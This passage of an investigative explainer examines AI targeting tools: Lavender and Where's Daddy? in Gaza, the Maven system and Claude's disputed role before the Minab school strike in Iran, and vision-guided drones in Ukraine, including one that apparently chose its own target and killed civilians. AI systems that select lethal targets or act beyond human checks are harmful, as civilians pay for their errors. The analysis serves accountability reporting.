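Next, Where's Daddy? tracks the person and alerts a targeting officer when he gets home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function, but confirmed no further technical details. The organization warns that phone location cannot reliably show where a particular person is. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The 90% figure may miss many of these mistakes, since it came from checking whether people in a sample were affiliated with Hamas, not who would later have their phones.

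Finally, an officer compares the number of civilians expected in the house with the number permitted for a target of that rank. Three sources said that, to save expensive bombs, the army used only unguided ones on junior militants, which could bring down the whole house.

### The officers' claims and the army's replies

Some claims have more support than others. The table shows how many of Abraham's sources support each one and includes the IDF's reply to the Guardian, which had received the findings before publication.

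| Claim | Sources | IDF reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender flagged about 37,000 people | Four | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| About 10% of those flagged were not members | Several | The IDF uses no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one |
| An officer checked each person for about 20 seconds | One | Analysts must examine each target independently |
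| The army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two | Staff assess each target individually, not by category |
| It permitted more than 100 for some senior commanders | At least two | The IDF does not strike when expected civilian harm is excessive |
| It preferred to bomb militants at home | Several | The IDF "outright rejects" any policy of killing tens of thousands in their homes |

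An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. UPI (2024), which reported his remarks, found the IDF's distinction between a database and a target list unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas member, and a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. Both sides could be describing the same program, because a database of scores becomes a target list once commanders tell staff to treat everyone above a certain score as approved.

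The denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to believe, because there is evidence against it that does not depend on anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". It believes the tool is either Lavender or built on the same technology.

The IDF bases its account of human checks on its directives, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. These accounts could both be true if the directives required an independent examination and busy officers reduced it to a voice check. The IDF could help settle how thorough the checks were by publishing how often analysts rejected people Lavender had flagged.

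The officers' accounts also conflict. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the army approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and another source said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks after the war began. If E. is right, the army may have relied fully on Lavender only briefly. The 37,000 figure is the number of people flagged at the peak, and nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked.

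### What happens when officers lower the threshold

The reported 90% is Lavender's precision only at the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and no outsider has audited it.

The 90% figure can be roughly checked against Israel's own estimate of Hamas's size, which +972 Magazine puts at about 30,000 members. If 90% of the 37,000 people flagged were militants, Lavender would have correctly flagged 33,300, more than Hamas's estimated membership. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender missed almost nobody in either group. More likely, precision was below 90% at the peak, or the army was using a broad definition of "member".

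Precision can be low even when a test looks excellent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members. It catches 90% of the members, or 27,000 people, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 970,000, or 9,700 people. Only about 74% of the 36,700 people it flags are members.

Now suppose officers can set the threshold higher or lower. These numbers are also invented.

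| Threshold | Members caught | Others wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21,000 (70%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 22,940 | 92% |
| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 74% |
| Low | 28,500 (95%) | 29,100 (3%) | 57,600 | 49% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 20,900 names, but only 1,500 of them are members. If officers lower it because they have used up the existing list, all their new targets come from the added names, of which only 7% are members, compared with 49% of the full list. A check made at the high threshold would still have shown that 92% were members.

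B. described this kind of pressure, saying that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold" while superiors shouted for more. He added that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Abraham doesn't report the precision at those lower thresholds, so the real effect could be smaller or larger than in the example.

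### What reporting in 2025 and 2026 added

Reporting in 2025 focused largely on American companies. The Associated Press found in February that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models by March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been in the week before the Hamas attack. It also reported that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which could then be cross-checked with Israel's own targeting systems. In March, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training its own large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations.

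In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated, said in September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Noon Post, an outlet that calls the Israeli military "the occupying army", describes the cloud companies as "technical partners" in Israel's operations. In the better-supported reports, the companies' products are used at the start of the chain, for storage, transcription and translation. An error at that stage could still affect a person's score later, but none of these reports describes a commercial model choosing a person or building to attack.

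Abraham and Rachel Szor then made the documentary *NAZA*, which opened at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, and it features 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports testimony that officers hacked targets' phones and listened to them talking with their families, sometimes until shortly before the strike. WBOI's review, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), adds that Where's Daddy? used children's words to confirm that their fathers were at home. If so, some officers had far better evidence than a phone's location that a target was home, and knew that children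 were inside.

The film does not independently confirm the earlier articles, since its directors write in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimony as news reports. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the 24 people discuss different subjects, so they do not all corroborate each other, and that the film-makers did not ask the IDF for a reply. Only one interviewee supports the film's most striking number, an approved strike with 500 expected civilian deaths. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most of the witnesses produced estimates and did not make the final decisions. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation. Because every witness is anonymous, outsiders can't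 check which of them had that role.

Rehak and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock argue in a June 2026 paper that Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of armed conflict. Their account of the system also relies heavily on the +972 reporting, so the paper adds legal and technical analysis but little new evidence about what happened.

### Three causes of civilian deaths

Civilians could have died because the software flagged the wrong man, because commanders permitted many civilian deaths in a strike on a militant, or because the army chose to attack men at home. To separate these causes, suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each containing one flagged man and ten relatives, and everybody inside dies. If 90 of the men are militants, the strikes kill ten wrongly flagged men and 1,000 relatives, or 1,010 civilians in all.

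If the army identified every man correctly, it would cancel the ten mistaken strikes, but the remaining strikes would still kill 900 civilians. If it instead attacked all 100 men away from home and bystanders, the only civilians killed would be the ten wrongly flagged men. If it allowed no more than five civilian deaths per strike, it could not bomb any of these houses.

**Wrong identification** is the cause the evidence ties most directly to the software. The officers said Lavender mistakenly flagged police, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name, among others. But Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, so the number of people who died this way is unknown.

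Commanders set the permissive limits on civilian deaths. B. said that after the first week the limit for a junior militant fell from 15 civilians to five, which made attacks very difficult because the army couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was home. Commanders then raised the limit again. Lavender could have produced the same list at either limit. A US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said that a strike with 15 expected civilian deaths needed special permission from the head of Central Command, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

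Software did affect how well the limits worked. Abraham reports that automated estimates of the number of civilians in each house were inaccurate. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data that the IDF had posted online by mistake, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. A limit of five will not protect 20 people sheltering in a house if the program counts only five of them.

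Israel bombed homes before either system is known to have been in use. In the 2014 war, 606 people died in families whose homes Israel bombed, about a quarter of the war's civilian deaths. After October 2023, Abraham's sources say, the army extended the practice from senior commanders to every member of Hamas's armed wing. The IDF replies that Hamas places its fighters among civilians. The officers partly agreed, but said that no military activity took place in the homes hit in these strikes. People made the decision to strike homes, and the software made it practical by linking thousands of men to addresses and reporting when they arrived. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed down.

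Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that this increase in scale did more harm than the software's errors. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. He was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who likewise describe the purpose of such systems as "target expansion, not refinement".

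The testimony supports the claim that software ended the shortage of targets that had slowed earlier wars. An officer who used the automated programs said that if one strike fell through, another 36,000 people were waiting. According to E., the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save bombs. Ben Daniel goes too far, however, when he claims that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. Ben Daniel himself reports that Netanyahu told the army to forget about targets and bring down buildings, which doesn't require a scoring program.

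## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command (Centcom) had prepared the day's targets with the Maven Smart System, and Pentagon investigators have reportedly concluded that some of its staff relied too much on the software. The error was an outdated entry in an intelligence database, and the dispute is over why neither staff nor software caught it, whereas much of the dispute in Gaza was over what a program had inferred about people.

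Nearly everything known about what happened inside Centcom comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the fullest account, based on interviews by Bloomberg's reporters with people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. CNN has its own sources, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them also spoke to Bloomberg. The evidence for the site's history is better because commercial satellite images show it.

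### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled it a legitimate military target for that reason. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, the school became physically separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, brightly painted walls and playgrounds. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that 403 children attended the Shajarah Tayyebeh school by the time of the strike.

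At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019. But the system that held those remarks was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who told the Associated Press that the staff who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

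NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the image from 2018, because seven-year-old images would date from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or somebody may have looked at a playground without recognising it. Newer and sharper images would prevent the first kind of mistake but not necessarily the second.

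### A thousand targets in a day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, which was three times the average rate for the first 38 days of the war. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's findings, reports that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, leaving staff only days to assess and approve the whole target list.

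The Guard's navy was high on that list because it defends the Persian Gulf and can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Maven received the Minab site under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and recommended striking it on the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

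The work that Maven shortened included assessing how each target served the aims of the operation. Checking whether a building's database entry is still correct is a separate task, so the time saved does not mean that checks on the school fell from hours to minutes. A list prepared quickly can still be checked carefully afterwards. But the faster Centcom could fill a list, the more targets its reviewers had to check before the deadline.

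Under US doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders review a proposed target. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military label stayed high through these stages. That confidence was weak evidence that the label was correct if everyone started from the same database entry. A lawyer, for instance, can confirm that a Guard naval facility is a lawful target without learning that the building is a school.

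Planners did not have the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists review the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams, leaving Centcom with one specialist instead of ten. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated who was likely to be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. It is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site, since a specialist with the same database and old images might have reached the same conclusion.

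The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that was updating them, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work. He added that staff already knew the lists were out of date while he was there. The cuts therefore removed a chance to correct faults the lists already had.

### The morning of the strike

The strike took place on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. The missiles struck at about 10:45, according to a provincial governor cited in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One father had driven his son away ten minutes before he heard the explosions.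 He had offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father.

Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives the number as at least three. The Associated Press could not verify the number but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that normally flies to coordinates planners have chosen in advance, so the crew could have fired it without seeing the school. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Drop Site News obtained pictures of fragments from the site and that a weapons inspector identified the fragments as Tomahawk parts. Iran is not known to have Tomahawks.

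Counts of the dead still differ, partly because Iran restricted foreign reporters and shut down the internet on the first day of the war.

| Who counted | Dead | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, March | At least 175 | "Scores" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Iranian authorities, early figure | 168 | No breakdown | Tehran Times |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified | Associated Press |
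| Minab prosecutor, later figure | 156 | 120 pupils | Tehran Times |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The Airwars count has the best support, because its researchers spent months identifying 157 people by name. The difference between 120 pupils and 123 children may be three children who did not attend the school. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reported a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, but 168 is probably the total number of dead rather than the number of children.

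### What Claude did inside Maven

Reports conflict on how much Anthropic's Claude was involved in selecting targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the New York Times reported that Claude does not itself create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting them.

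The figure of 1,000 is suspiciously close to the number of targets that US forces hit that day. Somebody may have mistaken a count of strikes for a count of suggestions, or credited Claude with all of Maven's output. The reports may also use "suggest" loosely. According to The New Indian Express, the Washington Post reported in March that AI inside Maven helped to generate and prioritise targets. A model that only prioritised an existing list would not generate targets, but it could still affect which ones Centcom attacked first.

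The Minab site had been in the database for years, so finding it did not require a model. Officials have not said publicly whether Claude ranked the site, summarised its file or had nothing to do with it. Without that information, we cannot conclude that Claude chose the school or rule out that it helped move the site up the list.

### Why nobody caught the old record

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

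CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes including the one on the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's earlier report, in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

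Both accounts could be true if commanders knew about the warnings and their staff did not. That depends on whether Maven showed the warnings to its users, which nobody has disclosed. If it did, staff had little reason to assume the records were current, and misplaced trust in the software explains less of what happened. If Maven imported the records without the warnings, it made doubtful information look reliable, and the software is more to blame.

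A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has a commercial interest in avoiding blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may therefore be right about its legal duties even if its product encouraged staff to check less.

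The outdated record is the best-supported part of the account. Reuters (2026) reported it as a possible cause in March, citing two sources, and the satellite images and the official who spoke to the Associated Press also support it. The claim about over-reliance on Maven comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Other outlets, including NDTV, repeat it without adding independent support.

### Which failures depended on AI

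In March, a Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The term "semi-autonomous" fits the strike loosely at best, because no account describes the software approving the target or the missile choosing it.

Several of the failures could have happened without any machine learning. Analysts did not update the DIA's label after the building stopped being part of the base, and the note from 2019 went into a system that did not share data with the targeting database. People decided to leave the civilian-harm team out of planning and, according to CNN's sources, to disregard the warnings. Similar errors predate these tools. In 1999 a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners got the location of their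 intended target wrong and the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address.

AI probably did make the size of the list possible. Planning a similar number of targets reportedly took months before the Iraq war of 2003. Working by hand with only days available, Centcom might have had to begin this war with far fewer. A longer list leads to more mistaken strikes even if the risk for each target is the same. If, to use an invented figure, one target record in 500 wrongly described a civilian building as military, a list of 100 targets would contain 0.2 such errors on average and a list of 1,000 would contain two. The longer list would therefore produce ten times as many mistaken strikes unless reviewers caught the errors.

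But a shorter list might not have saved this school. The Guard's navy was a priority, so planners who could prepare only 100 targets might still have included the Minab site. Reviewers would have had more time for each target, but that would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a recent image. The walls and separate entrances were visible in images that anyone could buy.

Misplaced trust is more specific to the software, because people don't expect a paper list to detect its own errors. Staff who believed that Maven would catch stale intelligence had less reason to check for it themselves. How much this mattered in Minab depends on how many of the people who handled the file believed this, and the officials cited by Bloomberg said only that "some" did.

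The evidence so far suggests that old intelligence put the school in danger, and that the demand for a very large attack at short notice made the error harder to catch. AI helped Centcom meet that demand and may have made its staff less careful, but it is not known to have introduced the false claim that the building was military.

### The United Nations finding

In September an independent United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times reports that the mission examined two strikes from the first day of the war, the one on the school and one in Lamerd that spread tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

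The mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school in Minab was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". An honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime, so the case depends heavily on what commanders knew. The mission's conclusion is easier to defend if they knew the intelligence was badly out of date and went ahead to save time, as CNN's sources say, than if everyone involved sincerely trusted the label. The Pentagon has not published its own findings, which could help settle the question.

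Common Dreams reports that the mission also found the school to be "the intended point of impact". This counts against the idea that a missile meant for the base went astray, but it does not mean that anyone intended to hit a school. Planners could have aimed at the building because they believed it belonged to the Guard.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an active Guard cruise missile base. The Associated Press also places the school and the base within the same outer wall. But a school does not become a lawful target because it is next to one. Planners who knew about the children would also have had to weigh the danger to them before striking other buildings in the compound, and could have considered attacking at night.

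Washington does not appear to have formally rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "The United States does not target civilians", which does not address the finding that verification was inadequate. President Trump first suggested Iran was to blame. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of US missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

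### New checks and an unpublished report

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg about the functions and said they had already caught some anomalies. The person did not say how many anomalies they had caught or how many bad records they had missed.

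Whether such a check would have prevented the strike depends on which data it can access. It could not have found the analyst's note, which was in a system not connected to Maven, but it might have detected the conflict between an old label and newer images. Another warning would achieve little if commanders could bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones. The new functions could even strengthen the belief that Maven will catch whatever people miss. A rule against approving any target without a recent image would be harder to ignore.

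In October, Centcom hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm, and Cooper has told Congress that the command is working to improve in this area. The Pentagon has been slower to explain the strike. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. CNN's sources say that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage. A US official told CNN that a separate internal investigation was meant to replace it, but one of CNN's sources said that both could have happened at once.

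The internal investigation began in March, and its findings reached Centcom in April. CNN's sources say Centcom then restricted them to a handful of officers, although they might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran. The US official attributed the delay to years-old failures that needed further examination. By contrast, after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

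In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon personnel that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said that the investigation was still under way. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not disclosed its conclusions. It does not seem to have released them since.

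Relatives of the dead are seeking compensation from the United States in an Iranian court, which held its first hearing in late November. Iran says it has also begun legal action in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites Iranian state television.

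Members of Congress have pressed for the findings since at least the summer (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Both chambers have since put demands into their drafts of the annual defence policy bill. The Senate's draft would limit Hegseth's travel spending until his department releases certain operational information, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026). The House version, which Representative Sara Jacobs introduced, would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the final report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon could delay by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished, and there would be no guarantee that the public would see the report.

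CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July because they objected to the administration's handling of the war. According to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, negotiators were still working on the final text in early December, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill.

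## Ukraine: drones that recognise targets, and strikes on energy sites

Most small strike drones in Ukraine carry a camera all the way to the target, whereas the Tomahawk missiles that hit the school in Minab probably flew to coordinates that planners had chosen in advance. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted some of their drones with computers that steer using the camera's images. This brings machine learning into the engage step of the kill chain. Usually a person still picks the target and the computer only completes the approach. In July 2026, however, a Russian drone that had apparently picked its own target killed three civilians.

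Drones matter more in this war than in any before it. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, claims they cause about 95% of Russian casualties at the front, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*.

### How terminal guidance works

The most common type of drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. The pilot needs one radio link for the video and another for commands, and Russian forces jam both. Pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. With terminal guidance, software completes the approach without the pilot.

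A pilot marks a target, such as a rocket launcher, on the screen. The drone's software then finds the target in each new video frame and corrects the course towards it, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, described this method to Business Insider, whose report the Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg relays. He added that a steep dive can also break the connection to the Hornet, a longer-range drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal.

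Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, so they can lose a target when it passes under a tree. Newer ones use a vision model to keep tracking it through shadow and tree cover. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, reports that onboard models recognise targets from an average of 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this "task-level autonomy".

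The pilot is in the loop until marking the target. After that, the pilot is on the loop and can usually override the software for as long as the link lasts. Once the link fails, nobody can stop the attack. The Hornet can strike at 200 km/h, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, and at that speed the last kilometre takes 18 seconds. If the link has failed and a bus pulls up beside the target in those 18 seconds, the pilot may not see it and cannot call off the strike. The pilot therefore has to check for civilians before marking the target, and can only guess who will be there when the drone arrives.

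### Delta and the automatic search of drone video

Ukraine collects sightings of targets in Delta, a digital map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet. Reconnaissance drones stream their video into a part of Delta called Vezha, where several operators can watch the same stream and log what they see. Each logged tank or gun then appears on the map with screenshots.

The ministry's Avengers software searches this video for equipment. According to CSIS, volunteers started it in 2022 by training models on footage from roadside cameras, which became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along its roads. The team switched to drone video and found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

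Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the Avengers software analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and can cut the time analysts spend looking for signs of the enemy by up to 90%. In early 2025, people still did most of the classifying. The software also ranks live streams by how much activity they show, so operators can ignore drones circling over empty fields. However, a stream showing a hidden launcher in a quiet area could rank low until the launcher fired.

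Delta also supplies most of the 5 million labelled frames that the ministry makes available to developers for training drone models. The frames show vehicles, aircraft and groups of infantry. CSIS reports that the Avengers team sets aside images, including some of tanks under nets and in bushes, to measure false alarms. The ministry does not seem to have published the results, so outsiders do not know the precision of Avengers or of the drone models trained on the ministry's data.

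### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

Bondar's study gives the best-known figures. Drone strikes succeed about 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, and about 70 to 80% with it. Ukrainian forces can then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. It doesn't describe a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. It counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, though such a strike may not destroy an armoured vehicle. CSIS puts the gain at three to four times, but that fits its own percentages only if the unguided rate was near 20%. If the unguided rate was 10%, the gain would be seven or eight times.

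DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports newer, preliminary data from one brigade, which show an increase from 20% to 80% using a module that costs about $70 from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. This supports CSIS's estimate, but one brigade's early results may reflect good pilots or easy targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the older CSIS figures in April 2026.

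Bohdan, who flies drones for Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked badly against vehicles on rough ground. The Decoder, by contrast, reports that the most widely used module can follow targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Both could be right, since a truck on a straight road is easier to track than a slower one bouncing across a field. Terminal guidance probably still raises hit rates considerably, because the drone can keep steering after it loses contact with its pilot.

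Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built about 2 million drones of all kinds. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of AI began on first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026.

### Drones that search an area

Ukraine calls strikes up to 200 km behind the front "middle strikes". The software does more on these flights, according to the Defence Ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). An operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer works out the drone's position by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, so it does not need satellite navigation. The vision model then looks for military equipment, marks what it recognises for tracking and steers the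 drone into a dive.

This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance that a human always makes the final decision to engage. A person may still confirm the marker over Starlink. But Nick Brown of the defence analysis company Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto targets "as they find them" (quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova, 2026). Zhluktenko, by contrast, says the Hornet's operator locks the target. If Brown is right, the human decision is to attack whatever military equipment is in the area. The ministry could settle this by saying whether a drone may attack an object that no person has seen.

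### Refineries and power stations

Ukraine's attacks deep inside Russia have seriously damaged oil refineries and caused fuel shortages across the country, according to a Reuters interview with Fedorov that the Greek outlet Reporter.gr relayed in August 2026. His strategy as minister included weakening the Russian economy by blowing up oil-export terminals. We can't infer from the damage or the strategy what guided the drones. A refinery is large and doesn't move, so a drone needs to track only its own position to reach it. Matching the ground to satellite images would help if Russia jammed satellite navigation, and a vision model could pick out a particular part of the site. Ukraine does not seem to have confirmed that its drones did either at a refinery.

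Ukraine has been more open about Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. It said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads activated automatically when they reached their targets. This official claim concerns attacks on bombers at airfields, and is not enough to show that drones used against refineries work the same way.

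Russia has bombed Ukrainian power stations and substations since October 2022, in addition to attacking the grid through computer networks. Many of these strikes use Shahed-type drones, which can fly to preset coordinates without any machine learning. Russia also has drones with more computing power. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes two, the V2U and the MS001, in which Ukraine found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and image recognition. There seems to be no published evidence linking a drone that chose its own target to an attack on the grid.

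Ukraine can examine Russian wreckage for evidence of onboard AI, but its own systems are known mainly from official statements.

| Weapon or operation | What hardware or officials show | What is still a claim or a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya drone | Reporters photographed the computer in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed it was a Jetson Orin | That its software chose targets |
| Russian V2U drone | Ukrainian military intelligence reports a Jetson Orin | That it chose targets in combat |
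| Russian S-71M missile | Ukrainian military intelligence reports a Jetson computer | That AI guided it |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drones | The ministry says they recognise and track targets | How accurately, and whether a person approves each one |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Fedorov says a fully autonomous system attacked fuel depots and military equipment | That no civilians died |
| Ukrainian strikes on refineries | The damage | Any use of onboard AI |

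The clearest official account of Ukraine using AI in a strike on an energy site concerns the Crimean fuel depots, but Fedorov is the only source. The best evidence of Russia using AI in such a strike comes from a petrol station.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Molniya drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city 14 km from the front. One dived at a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that Russian operators had chosen the station, but that the drone itself had selected its target there, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* relay the evidence.

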